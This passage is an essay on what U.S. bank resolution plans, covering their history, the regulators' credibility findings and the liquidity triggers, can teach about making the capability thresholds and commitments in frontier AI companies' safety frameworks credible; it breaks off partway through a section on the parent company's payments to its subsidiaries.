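# Lessons from bank living wills for credible frontier AI safety plans and commitments

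## What bank living wills and AI safety frameworks are

A living will, or resolution plan, is a document in which a large bank explains how it could fail and wind down in an orderly way without a government rescue. Large banks in the United States have had to file them since 2012. They file the plans with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which supervises the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of banks that fail. The two agencies read the plans and can reject one as not credible. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. AI companies began publishing these in 2023.

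Bank living wills and AI safety frameworks both describe what a firm will do in a future emergency. The firm writes them when promises are easy to make, and outsiders have to judge in advance whether to believe them. Bank regulators have an eleven-year head start on that problem, and their record includes rejected plans, revised plans and, in 2023, some very large bank failures.

### Lehman, AIG and the search for a third option

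Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy early on September 15, 2008. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) reports that Lehman had $700 billion in assets, more than 7,000 legal entities, and over 900,000 positions in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Lehman officials had estimated that dissolving the firm might take six months, even with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On September 14 they learned that they would get no support.

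Bankruptcy normally freezes a company's contracts so that creditors can't each seize whatever assets they can. Derivatives were exempt, so most of Lehman's trading partners rushed to terminate theirs, and then could not agree with Lehman on who owed what. In one dispute, Lehman claimed $484 million from a firm that claimed $217 million from Lehman. Meanwhile, a $62 billion money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its investors would take losses, and over the rest of the week investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds.

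A day after Lehman's filing, the government rescued AIG, a giant insurer, by lending it $85 billion in exchange for 79.9 percent of the company. In October, Congress authorized up to $700 billion more for troubled institutions. The Treasury eventually paid out $443.5 billion, of which roughly $245 billion went to banks, according to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026). Most of the rescued institutions repaid the money with interest, but this did little to calm the public, which had borne the risk of losses at firms that had never shared their profits with it.

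The government had tried unprepared bankruptcy, which spread the panic, and bailouts, which were politically impossible to repeat. Living wills were an attempt at a third option, a bankruptcy prepared in advance. The Obama administration put "Rapid Resolution Plans" in its June 2009 reform proposals, where hardly anyone noticed them, and the FDIC pushed Congress to adopt them. They became section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that President Obama signed in July 2010.

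### What the law asks for

Section 165(d), in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires large bank holding companies, which own a bank and usually other businesses, to report periodically on how they would go through a "rapid and orderly resolution" if they failed. The plan must describe the group's ownership structure, assets, debts and contracts, and identify its major counterparties and who holds its collateral. It must also explain how well the insured bank is protected from trouble in the group's other businesses. These requirements cover many of the problems seen in Lehman's failure.

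Congress first set the size threshold at $50 billion in assets and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The duty also applies to nonbank financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises, but the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, notes that there are currently none.

A joint rule of the two agencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019), sets out the details. The most complex banks file every two years and the others every three. A bank's board of directors must approve the plan. The bank must allow for the possibility that it fails during a severe recession, and it may not count on extraordinary government support to prevent the failure. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. Suska puts the typical public section at fifteen to thirty pages, while the full document reportedly runs to tens of thousands.

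This is the holding-company plan, and it assumes ordinary bankruptcy. The insured-bank plan is a separate filing, which the FDIC began requiring in 2012 from deposit-taking banks with $50 billion or more in assets. The FDIC's *Statement on Resolution Plans for Insured Depository Institutions* (2021) says this plan is meant to help the FDIC prepare to resolve the bank itself under a different law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. When an American bank fails, the FDIC takes it over instead of a bankruptcy court. It typically does so on a Friday evening and tries to have depositors served again by Monday morning, most often by selling the failed bank's assets and deposits to a healthy bank.

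Zhang thinks the holding-company plan is a mistake because it asks the largest and most dangerous groups to plan for bankruptcy, the process Congress took ordinary banks out of. In the decades before the FDIC's founding in 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years and depositors got back a fraction of their money, so those who knew this withdrew their money at the first hint of trouble. The objection is fair, and the best answer regulators and banks have is a strategy that keeps the bank itself out of bankruptcy.

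### Single point of entry

The largest American banking groups now plan for a strategy that regulators call single point of entry. Under this strategy, only the parent company goes bankrupt, while its subsidiaries, including the insured bank, keep running.

Suppose a parent company raises $40 billion from shareholders and $60 billion from bondholders, and puts all of it into its subsidiaries. One subsidiary, a securities dealer, then loses $50 billion. The parent restores the dealer's capital, for instance by cancelling debts the dealer owes it, and files for bankruptcy. Its stakes in the subsidiaries, now worth $50 billion, pass to a new company. The shareholders lose their $40 billion. The bondholders receive the new company's $50 billion in value, so they lose $10 billion. Depositors and trading partners lose nothing, because they dealt with the subsidiaries, none of which has failed.

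This works only if the parent files for bankruptcy while it still has enough resources to recapitalize the subsidiary, and if the subsidiaries' counterparties keep their contracts in place when it files. Lehman's counterparties did not, as the parent's filing counted as a default under most of its subsidiaries' derivatives contracts and gave counterparties the right to terminate them.

The FDIC originally developed the strategy for Title II of the same act, a backup for cases where ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Under Title II, the FDIC rather than a court takes charge of the failed parent, with temporary public funding if necessary. Using Title II requires two-thirds votes at both the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC, plus a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President.

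### The test and the sanctions

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have to decide whether a holding-company plan is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. Congress did not define "credible". Commenters asked for a definition when the agencies wrote their first rule in 2011, but the agencies issued it without one. Suska objects that this keeps companies from knowing what standard they have to meet, and leaves the whole system open to challenge in court as arbitrary.

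The current rule comes closer to defining "credible". A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies agree could undermine the feasibility of the plan. A shortcoming is a lesser weakness that raises questions about feasibility, and if the bank doesn't fix it, the agencies may treat it as a deficiency next time. So "credible" roughly means "feasible", but the agencies still decide how to judge feasibility.

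A deficiency starts a sequence of steps:

1. The two agencies jointly notify the bank of the deficiencies, as they did with five banks in 2016.
2. The bank has 90 days to submit a revised plan, unless the agencies set a different deadline. The revision must include any changes to the business or corporate structure that the bank proposes to make so that the plan would work.
3. If the bank misses the deadline or the revision falls short, the agencies may jointly impose tougher requirements for capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), leverage (how much the bank borrows) or liquidity (the cash it can raise quickly). They may also restrict its growth, activities or operations. These measures last until the bank fixes the plan.
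4. If two more years pass without an adequate plan, the agencies may order the bank to sell off particular assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior financial regulators.

Forced divestiture is a serious threat, but the agencies must agree at every step, so if one of them is satisfied with a plan, they can't impose sanctions. *Resolution Plans* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the agencies review plans separately, though in similar ways. The sanctions are also optional and slow. The agencies normally have up to a year to respond to a plan, so a bank with a hopeless one could go more than three years after filing before the agencies ordered it to sell anything.

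The more surprising limit is that nobody has to follow the plan. Under the U.S. Code, a living will does not bind a bankruptcy court, a receiver or any other authority that handles the failure, and private parties cannot sue over it. The sanctions for a bad plan do nothing to make anyone follow a good one when the bank fails. Suska thinks even an ignored plan has some value, because the public can compare it with what the government improvises, and would like the law to make officials explain any departure from a plan they had accepted. That seems right to me only to the extent that the public can read the plan, and for the most part it can't.

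### Safety frameworks and their promises

AI safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

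Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A capability threshold serves as a trigger, a measurable condition, set in advance, at which a plan requires a decision or an action. It usually comes with a conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will do this".

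OpenAI's framework, as it stood in December 2025, contains a typical if-then commitment. If a model can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. People can at least try to measure whether a model provides that help, but under a voluntary framework the company decides what counts as "sufficiently". Eight of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting development of a model.

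### Three things people call credible

People who argue about whether a plan is credible are often arguing about different things.

They may mean that the plan would work, which is the sense used in the Dodd-Frank test. For example, a bank's parent company would need enough money to replenish its subsidiaries' funds, and an AI company's safeguards would need to stop a determined user from getting help with a pathogen. Good intentions are irrelevant here, since a sincere firm can have a plan that fails.

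They may instead mean that the firm would keep its promise. A bank's directors might have a workable plan for bankruptcy and still put off filing for another week, because filing wipes out their shareholders and waiting might save them. An AI company that has promised to pause faces a similar temptation if its competitors are still training models. Whether a firm keeps its promise depends on what it would lose by doing so when the time comes and on who can hold it to the promise, so better engineering doesn't help.

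Or they may mean that the regulator would carry out its threat. Bank regulators threaten to sanction banks for bad plans and, in effect, to let a giant bank fail without a bailout. Zhang doubts that they would carry out the second threat. In a panic, with lobbyists calling and millions of jobs at stake, officials are unlikely to choose an untested tool over a bailout that worked last time. If bankers expect this, they have less reason to take the plan seriously.

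### Checking a plan

A claim in a plan is testable if someone can find out before an emergency whether it is true. A bank that says it can list its largest counterparties within a day can demonstrate this at any time, but it can do little to prove in advance that its customers will stay calm during a crisis. Under the joint rule, the Federal Reserve does some testing of this kind by examining whether a bank's information systems can deliver the data behind its plan.

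A plan is enforceable if someone outside the firm has the legal power to penalize the firm, either for having a poor plan or for departing from a good one. A plan can be testable but not enforceable, as when a purely voluntary AI framework sets precise, testable thresholds that no outsider has the power to enforce.

Outside reviews of a plan also come in two kinds. Adequacy reviews assess whether the plan is good enough, and adherence reviews assess whether the company followed it. A company with a weak plan can pass an adherence review every year because it promised so little, and a company can pass an adequacy review with an excellent plan that it then ignores.

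Section 165(d) provides for little beyond a review of whether a living will is adequate, which makes sense because the document binds nobody when a bank actually fails. By contrast, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Developers are therefore legally required to follow their frameworks, although they still write the thresholds themselves.

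According to KPMG (2026), the FDIC proposed in 2026 to stop deciding whether the plans it requires from insured banks are credible, and to check only that they meet the filing requirements in all material respects. The table shows the position before any such change.

| | Holding-company plan | Insured-bank plan | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The parent company of a large banking group | The deposit-taking bank | The AI company |
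| Trigger | Severe financial distress or failure of the group | Failure of the bank | Usually, a model reaching a capability threshold |
| Reader | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC; the public sees a short section | Mainly the FDIC | The public and, under newer laws, regulators |
| Standard | Credible, and able to bring about an orderly bankruptcy | Credible, in the FDIC's judgement | The company's own, unless a law adds to it |
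| Sanction | Tighter financial requirements or limits on the business, then forced divestiture | FDIC enforcement | None if purely voluntary; legal liability where a law requires compliance |

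## 2012 to 2014: the first bank plans and their assumptions

Living wills appealed to reformers partly because lenders who expect a government rescue worry less about the risks large banks take. The Richmond Fed's *2014 Annual Report* argued that officials who want to avoid bailouts should try to commit themselves in advance. To make that commitment believable, they need to understand and have some control over what makes a bank hard to put through bankruptcy.

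Pre-commitment means limiting your own later choices so that other people believe you now. Feibelman (2011), in *Living Wills and Pre-Commitment*, thought living wills "could represent one of the major innovations" of the reforms after the crisis. According to Zhang, the bankruptcy scholar David Skeel hoped that a bank would start to simplify itself once it had written down how complicated and exposed it was.

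Skeel's hope depends on why banks are complicated. Writing a plan might help if a bank's structure is complicated because nobody ever looked at the whole of it, but a bank that profits from the complexity will describe it in the plan and keep it.

Feldman (2010), in *Forcing Financial Institution Change Through Credible Recovery/Resolution Plans*, expected banks to do the latter. Feldman, a senior vice president at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, was writing a few months before Dodd-Frank became law. He argued that planning for failure costs a bank's owners and employees money and brings them no benefit, since the damage it would prevent falls on other people. He also thought action planned for later would come too late. A bank builds up its thousands of subsidiaries over many years, but it can get into fatal trouble too quickly for anyone to untangle them.

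Feldman wanted supervisors to write the plans, using information from the banks, and to force changes while the banks were still healthy. He also wanted them to publish those changes, because lenders who saw no changes would keep expecting bailouts. He had a precedent in a July 2008 FDIC rule that required the largest banks to build systems that could separate insured deposits from uninsured ones. The FDIC adopted it even though most of the industry opposed it and some bankers argued that a bank should change its systems only once it was in difficulty. Congress later gave regulators the power to demand changes, but left the banks to write the plans.

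Legal scholars had doubts too. Adam Levitin wrote in his 2011 article *In Defense of Bailouts* that living wills were unlikely to prevent giant firms from failing or to help resolve them, and in 2012 Nizan Geslevich Packin published *The Case Against the Dodd-Frank Act's Living Wills*. The economist Simon Johnson called the whole exercise a "sham, meaningless boilerplate, and box checking", as Suska recounts. Yet by 2015 JPMorgan said it had more than a thousand employees working on its plan.

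### What the banks filed in 2012

Nine banking groups filed the first plans at the start of July 2012: Bank of America, Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and UBS. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street followed on October 1.

According to the FDIC's *Title I Resolution Plans* (2012), supervisors set the basic scenario and told each bank to assume that it alone had got into trouble. Some of their other instructions were harsh, requiring the bank to assume that all its important subsidiaries failed and that it could not borrow without collateral. But Goldman Sachs's *Summary of Resolution Plan* (2012) also lists some very favorable assumptions from supervisors, including that markets were working normally and that other financial firms were in good condition.

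Supervisors told the banks to assume, among other things, that a firm's failure "does not significantly disrupt the market", because other firms could take over its activities. Living wills were meant in large part to find out whether a giant bank could fail without disrupting the market, so this instruction came close to assuming the answer.

The law firm Morrison & Foerster, in *Living Wills* (2012), called these assumptions "somewhat optimistic" and noted that under them there would probably be willing buyers. It also defended them as a first step, since planning for a collapse of the whole system multiplies the possible scenarios and requires far more data. This is a decent reason to start with a calm scenario, provided that nobody treats a plan for calm markets as evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

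The banks then added assumptions of their own. JPMorgan Chase (2012), which had $2.3 trillion in assets, said publicly that its plan would resolve the firm "without systemic disruption" and without exposing taxpayers to losses. In its bankruptcy strategy, the parent company would file for bankruptcy and the main bank would get new capital, mostly by having its debt to the parent cancelled. If that fell short, JPMorgan would sell businesses until what remained had enough capital. It wrote that its businesses were "highly attractive" and that each unit would therefore have "multiple, diverse and not necessarily overlapping potential buyers".

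That might be true in an ordinary year, but in a crisis like 2008, many potential buyers for a large piece of JPMorgan would be short of money themselves, and all of them would know that the bank had to sell. The public section gives no names, prices or timetable that an outsider could check.

Other banks relied on buyers too. Goldman Sachs suggested that global financial institutions, private equity funds, insurers or sovereign wealth funds might buy its businesses. It admitted that any sale would have to be quick and would need fast, coordinated approval from regulators. Citigroup preferred to sell its securities dealers before the parent company failed, according to American Banker's *Cheat Sheet Big Banks Detail How They Can Be Broken Up*. It would therefore have to find a buyer just as the market was losing confidence in it. Its fallback was to liquidate the dealers.

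Goldman also cited its "strong financial position" at the end of 2011, including $171.6 billion in excess liquidity, to support its conclusion that it could be resolved. JPMorgan opened its strategy by describing its "fortress balance sheet". These are good reasons to think a bank won't fail soon, but they are little evidence of what happens if it does, because a failing bank has probably spent that money.

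Goldman warned that a real failure would probably look different from the scenario in its plan, and that other scenarios might change its choices. Plans are rarely this open about such limits. But the warning applies to the cases people most wanted the plan for.

Outsiders had little chance to challenge any of this. Morrison & Foerster observed that a bank could have taken the first eight of the eleven parts of its public section almost entirely from its other public disclosures. Americans for Financial Reform (2013), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that JPMorgan had listed only 25 important entities and given almost no helpful information about its corporate structure. The group suggested adding a chart of the subsidiaries and who owned them.

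### The letters of August 2014

In April 2013 the agencies changed some of the required assumptions, identified five obstacles for the banks to address, and gave them until October to file a second round of plans. On August 5, 2014, the agencies sent each of the eleven banks a letter about its second plan.

In *Agencies Provide Feedback on Second Round Resolution Plans of "First-Wave" Filers* (2014), the Federal Reserve and FDIC found that the plans had improved somewhat since 2012. But they also found unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about the behavior of customers, counterparties, investors, regulators and clearing facilities, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and guarantee their trades. A bank can't control any of these parties, so a plan that needs customers to stay and foreign regulators to cooperate can fail even if the bank does everything it promised.

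The Federal Reserve (2014) published its own statement the same day, criticizing the banks for optimism about avoiding the consequences of bankruptcy and for "unsupported expectations" about the international side of a failure. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, wrote in *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers* (2014) that it would be "foolish" to assume that foreign governments would let money leave in a crisis. He expected them to keep a failing bank's local assets for local creditors, a practice called ring-fencing.

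The agencies also found that the banks had failed to make, "or even to identify", the changes in structure and practice that would make an orderly failure more likely. This counts against Skeel's theory. Two rounds of planning may be too few to test it, especially with so little guidance, but Feldman's prediction had held up better by then.

The agencies told the banks to show significant progress by July 1, 2015, on work that included:

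1. **Simpler legal structures.** Legal entities should line up better with lines of business. A business spread across many companies is hard to sell or close.
2. **A suitable holding company.** The parent's own structure should make the group easier to resolve. This matters a great deal under single point of entry, where only the parent goes bankrupt.
3. **Changes to financial contracts.** Counterparties should agree to a pause before they use certain rights to terminate contracts early because of a bankruptcy. Lehman's counterparties had no such pause.
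4. **Continuity of shared services.** JPMorgan, for example, had a company in India that processed transactions and ran call centers for other parts of the group. If a company like that stops work, healthy businesses elsewhere may stop too.
5. **Proof of operational capabilities.** Banks should demonstrate, for instance, that they can produce reliable information in time. Goldman had simply stated in 2012 that it saw no material gaps in its ability to provide data in a crisis.

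The first four would change the bank itself, and the fifth would give regulators something to test. In *Issuance of Joint Letters to the First-Wave Resolution Plan Filers*, FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg (2014) called the letters the most important step the agencies had yet taken on living wills. He had some stake in that judgement, but the agencies did at last ask for the kind of early change that Feldman had wanted.

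Hoenig doubted that the banks had made enough progress for any plan to work. No firm had shown where it would borrow the money to keep operating in bankruptcy. He also put the average leverage of the largest firms at nearly 22 to 1, against about 12 to 1 for the rest of the industry. If those ratios compare assets with the owners' capital, a fall of about 4.5 percent in asset values would wipe out the capital of a typical giant bank, while a typical smaller one could survive a fall of about 8 percent. A bank with less capital relative to its assets has less time to carry out any plan.

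### The split finding

The FDIC's board formally found that none of the eleven plans was credible or would facilitate an orderly resolution in bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's board did not make that finding, but it found "important shortcomings" and told the banks to take action. The law allows sanctions only when both agencies make the finding, so the FDIC's had no legal consequences for any bank.

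The two boards largely agreed about what was wrong with the plans and signed the same letters, but they disagreed about whether to fail the plans. The Federal Reserve pointed out that when the agencies issued their joint rule in 2011, they had said they did not expect to find the initial plans deficient. It added that the agencies had not yet given the banks joint guidance on the shortcomings of the 2013 plans, and it preferred to give the banks notice and specific steps to take before failing their plans.

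The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) made a similar complaint from the banks' side. The August letters were the first feedback these eleven companies had received on their individual plans, after three rounds of filings. Many banks in later waves, though generally less complex, had received more help, including specific questions and follow-up meetings.

Hoenig rejected the excuse. He said that bankruptcy law itself offered guidance, and that many of these banks employed teams of experts who planned restructurings for clients all over the world. He has a point about the worst assumptions, since Goldman didn't need a regulator to explain that buyers might be scarce in a crisis. But a bankruptcy statute doesn't specify how much cash a bank's parent should hold or how simple the bank's structure must be to satisfy regulators, so even a sincere bank had to guess.

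The vague standard also made the sanction harder for regulators to use. The agencies hadn't told the banks what a passing plan looked like, so the Federal Reserve had a respectable reason not to fail anyone.

The banks chose the convenient buyers their plans assumed, but supervisors had supplied the assumption of calm markets that made those buyers plausible. Preventing firms from choosing their own scenarios is therefore only part of the remedy. The scenario also has to be severe enough to expose a bad plan, and a regulator who wants the first round to go smoothly may be reluctant to choose one like that.

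Hoenig wanted the banks to publish more of their plans so that the market could judge their progress. But the agencies kept even their own feedback on the plans confidential until 2016, so the public learned of the August letters through press releases, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016). The ABA Banking Journal, covering a GAO report that year, noted that the agencies had not published their frameworks for assessing plans either.

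The agencies did agree to warn each bank that if its 2015 plan did not respond to the shortcomings in its letter, they expected to use their joint authority to find that the plan failed the law's requirements.

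## 2016: five plans rejected and the standard made concrete

The agencies carried out their 2014 warning on April 13, 2016. In *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016), the Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly found that five banks' 2015 plans were not credible or would not bring about an orderly bankruptcy. JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon had until October 1 to fix the deficiencies or face possible sanctions.

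The agencies disagreed about the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and neither agency rejected Citigroup's. They were still assessing the plans of four foreign banks. *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, which the table summarizes, gives their reasons.

| Bank | Federal Reserve | FDIC | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Rejected | Rejected | Estimates of cash needs; triggers |
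| Bank of New York Mellon | Rejected | Rejected | Shared services; strategy for its main bank; slow progress on legal structure |
| JPMorgan Chase | Rejected | Rejected | Estimates of cash needs; legal structure; winding down its trading; triggers |
| State Street | Rejected | Rejected | Shared services; legal structure; capital; estimates of cash needs |
| Wells Fargo | Rejected | Rejected | Errors in the plan; shared services; legal structure |
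| Goldman Sachs | Not rejected | Rejected | Derivatives; estimates of cash needs after bankruptcy |
| Morgan Stanley | Rejected | Not rejected | Its supply of cash for a resolution |
| Citigroup | Not rejected | Not rejected | Triggers, as a shortcoming only |

In August 2014 only the FDIC had formally rejected the eleven banks' plans. In 2016 each agency rejected a plan that the other let through, so one regulator's leniency alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Because the agencies disagreed, Goldman's and Morgan Stanley's weaknesses counted only as shortcomings rather than deficiencies. The two banks had until July 2017 to address them and faced no sanctions in the meantime. The Federal Reserve had to reissue its letter to Morgan Stanley because it had mislabelled the bank's weakness as a deficiency in a drafting error.

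Two expert agencies had read the same plans, applied the same legal test and twice reached opposite conclusions, so "credible" evidently still left a lot to judgement. GAO later looked at a sample of ten filers and found that regulators considered the nature of a weakness, the harm it might do and how likely that harm was, all of which reasonable people can judge differently.

Thomas Hoenig of the FDIC was as dissatisfied as he had been in 2014. He said that some firms had made more progress than others but that none had yet shown it could fail in an orderly way, Dawn reported. Rob Nichols, president of the bankers' trade association, was more optimistic and revived the "fortress balance sheet" argument of 2012. He pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars in capital that banks had added since the crisis, and said the industry was ready for "any economic circumstance that could arise",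 according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Find Certain Bank Living Wills 'Not Credible'* (2016).

### What a deficiency looked like

The agencies also published their letters to the banks for the first time, with many details blacked out. The letters were much more specific than the 2014 complaints.

JPMorgan's strategy depended on the parent company passing a large sum to its subsidiaries shortly before filing for bankruptcy. Some of that money was on deposit at a foreign branch. In their letter to the bank, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) warned that foreign regulators might ring-fence the money in a crisis. They also warned that the branch could be losing cash to outsiders and to other parts of JPMorgan at the same time. The parent might then have too little to support the subsidiaries.

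JPMorgan's cash forecasts also had gaps. The bank gave daily figures for the first seven and last four days of the runway, which is the period of distress before the bankruptcy filing. It gave them for only three days after the filing, so a subsidiary could have run out of money on the fourth day without the daily figures showing it.

JPMorgan's plans for selling businesses had a similar problem. In 2012 it had written confidently about many potential buyers. In 2016 the agencies found that its discussion of buyers for some businesses was so generic that it could apply to any business. For one possible sale, JPMorgan had properly analyzed only one obstacle, its contracts with key vendors, and had listed others, including regulatory approval, as things to address "at the time of the transaction".

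JPMorgan's board had playbooks, which are written instructions for what directors should do as the bank's condition worsens. The playbooks listed many actions but didn't link them to any specific trigger, so the directors wouldn't have known when to act.

In their letter to Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) said that material errors had forced the bank to resubmit its financial figures. The original figures for the main bank's liquid assets, and for how quickly it lost them, did not fit a bank that had failed. Several groups of executives had supposedly contributed to the plan before Wells Fargo submitted it, so the agencies questioned how much internal review had taken place.

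A bank can act on findings like these, and a regulator can check whether it has, for example by checking that the board's playbook has a trigger for each action. The public could check much less. The agencies had blacked out the name of JPMorgan's branch and the amounts at stake, so outsiders could see what kind of problem the bank had but not how big it was.

### Why the banks had been guessing

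The day before the agencies announced their findings, GAO published its report on how they reviewed living wills. Nearly all of the eight larger companies that GAO interviewed called credibility a subjective standard that regulators had not clearly defined. One said companies could waste time and money working toward an unclear objective. Even a bank that fixed every shortcoming listed in its last letter from the agencies could not be sure of passing.

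Officials replied that they needed room for judgement, because a weakness that is minor at one bank may be very serious at another. That is a good reason to apply the criteria flexibly, but not to keep them secret. GAO pointed out that the same agencies already published the manuals they used for ordinary bank examinations.

The timetable made matters worse by leaving banks little time to revise their plans. From 2012 to 2014, reviews took five to thirteen months and averaged about nine. Banks had to file every year, so they typically had three months to respond to feedback before the next plan was due. The FDIC said a bank could need up to three months to get its board's approval, which could leave no time to change the plan.

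Federal Reserve officials said their teams generally finished the reviews and internal write-ups in about four months. The delay came mainly afterwards, when the agencies spent most of the time deciding what to do about the problems and agreeing on the wording of the feedback. So the agencies were partly responsible for the slow progress they had complained about in 2014.

GAO recommended that the agencies disclose how they assess plans and give banks more time. The agencies agreed, and GAO counted the April announcement as carrying out both recommendations because the agencies had published their assessment framework and moved the next full filing for all eight banks to July 2017. In October 2016, the five rejected banks had to file only their fixes. GAO also cautioned that nobody could be certain the largest banks' plans would work, partly because no bank had ever used one.

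### The 2016 guidance

Along with the letters, the Federal Reserve and FDIC released *Guidance for 2017 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions By Domestic Covered Companies*, their fullest answer to the complaints about vagueness. Its central idea is that a bank should calculate how much money its subsidiaries would need after the parent fails, and make sure the parent files for bankruptcy while that much is left.

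The bank first estimates how much capital each important subsidiary would need, after the parent files for bankruptcy, to keep operating or wind down in an orderly way. The loss forecasts must be conservative, and the subsidiary must end up meeting the regulatory standard for a "well-capitalized" firm. If it has no capital requirements of its own, it should reach the level that normally earns an investment-grade credit rating.

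The agencies did not require a bank to assume total losses larger than the loss-absorbing capacity it would have to hold under a rule the Federal Reserve had proposed. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without planning for larger losses, although those are the most likely to make its strategy fail.

Then the bank estimates liquidity. For each subsidiary, it works out:

- the minimum cash needed for daily operations, including payments that must go out before others come in
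- the largest additional funding need the subsidiary would face before it stabilizes, supported by day-by-day forecasts

Together these give the amount the subsidiary needs after the parent files. The agencies explained in the FDIC's *Resolution Plan FAQs* that banks should base both the capital and the liquidity estimates on the "severely adverse" scenario from the Federal Reserve's stress tests. That scenario is a severe recession, whereas in 2012 supervisors had told banks to assume calm markets.

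The bank also has to decide whether to keep its money in its subsidiaries or at the parent. Money in a subsidiary will be there when that subsidiary needs it, but may be hard to move if a different one gets into trouble. The parent can send its money wherever the losses are, but the money might not arrive. The agencies told banks to do some of both.

Under the guidance, a bank also can't assume that one subsidiary's surplus cash will be available to another. In a hypothetical group, thirty days of stress might leave the main bank with $20 billion more cash than it needs, an American securities dealer $12 billion short and a London dealer $8 billion short. The surplus and the shortfalls cancel out across the group, but the parent must still hold $20 billion to cover the two dealers. The rule is meant for cases like the cash in JPMorgan's foreign branch.

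Next, the bank sets triggers based on these estimates. The parent has to file for bankruptcy before the group's liquid assets fall below what the subsidiaries would need, and it needs enough time before filing to send them money, prepare the court papers and assemble the relevant boards. The bank must base its triggers on capital and market measures as well as liquidity, and link each trigger to specific actions.

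The playbooks list those actions, who is responsible for them, and the time allowed. They must also cover matters such as how a planned action fits with directors' legal duties and what happens when the same people sit on the boards of the parent and a subsidiary.

A bank's legal structure matters partly because it determines the path money takes to reach a subsidiary. JPMorgan's main bank owned its London securities dealer through several intermediate companies, and the agencies warned that this chain could complicate or delay an effort to recapitalize the dealer. The guidance called for clear lines of ownership, few intermediate companies and businesses that the group could sell separately. Banks had to keep financial statements, valuations and legal assessments of those businesses ready for buyers and update them every year.

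Each plan also depends partly on a bankruptcy judge. The eight banks had signed an industry agreement that temporarily stops counterparties from terminating derivatives when a parent fails. To keep that protection, the parent must ask the court on the first day of bankruptcy to approve arrangements for the guarantees it has given on its subsidiaries' contracts. The agencies told banks to plan for a refusal and to prepare their arguments in advance, including a response to creditors who say they have had no time to object.

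Cleary Gottlieb described the new standard as requiring banks to show that they could put their plans into operation at an "almost step-by-step" level. In 2012, banks had only needed to describe a strategy.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented group has $150 billion in liquid assets. Its managers estimate that after the parent fails, the main bank would need $40 billion, the American dealer $20 billion and the London dealer $10 billion, for a total of $70 billion. These numbers are made up, and the example assumes that the parent can get its money to whichever subsidiary needs it.

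The managers expect a serious run to drain $6 billion a day, and they need four days to prepare a bankruptcy filing. They set the triggers by working backward:

- **Filing trigger:** $70 billion plus one day's outflow, or $76 billion.
- **Preparation trigger:** $76 billion plus four days' outflow, or $100 billion.
- **Early-warning trigger:** $100 billion plus five days' outflow, or $130 billion.

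Now the group gets into trouble. It loses $5 billion a day for four days and $6 billion a day after that.

| Day | Liquid assets | Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 billion | None | Normal monitoring |
| 4 | $130 billion | Early warning | The treasurer informs senior managers and the board, and updates the forecasts daily |
| 9 | $100 billion | Preparation | The parent passes its spare money to the subsidiaries, and lawyers prepare the filing |
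| 13 | $76 billion | Filing | The board must decide that day whether to file |

If the directors file on day 13, the subsidiaries have $76 billion to cover a need of $70 billion. If they wait three more days in the hope of finding a buyer, only $58 billion is left, and the group is $12 billion short. That shortfall is more than the London dealer's entire need.

The triggers depend heavily on the forecast of how fast money will leave. If the outflow doubles to $12 billion a day after day 9, the group reaches the filing trigger in two days, when the lawyers are halfway through their work. By the time the papers are ready on day 13, the group has $52 billion, which is $18 billion less than it needs, so the plan fails even though every trigger worked as designed.

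The $70 billion estimate could also change. In their FAQs, the agencies said a bank's methods should be flexible enough to handle conditions that differ from the assumed recession, which makes sense because a real crisis won't match the scenario exactly. But revising the estimate also moves the trigger, and managers who want more time to save the bank would have a reason to revise it downward.

Even an accurate trigger only forces the board to decide. The directors can still vote to wait, and section 165(d) provides no penalty for ignoring the playbook.

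### Binding the parent to pay

The step on day 9 is legally risky because the parent is about to go bankrupt and is giving its subsidiaries money that its own creditors want. Those creditors might ask a court to block the payment or to recover it afterward as a fraudulent transfer. The directors might also hesitate for fear of breaching their duties.

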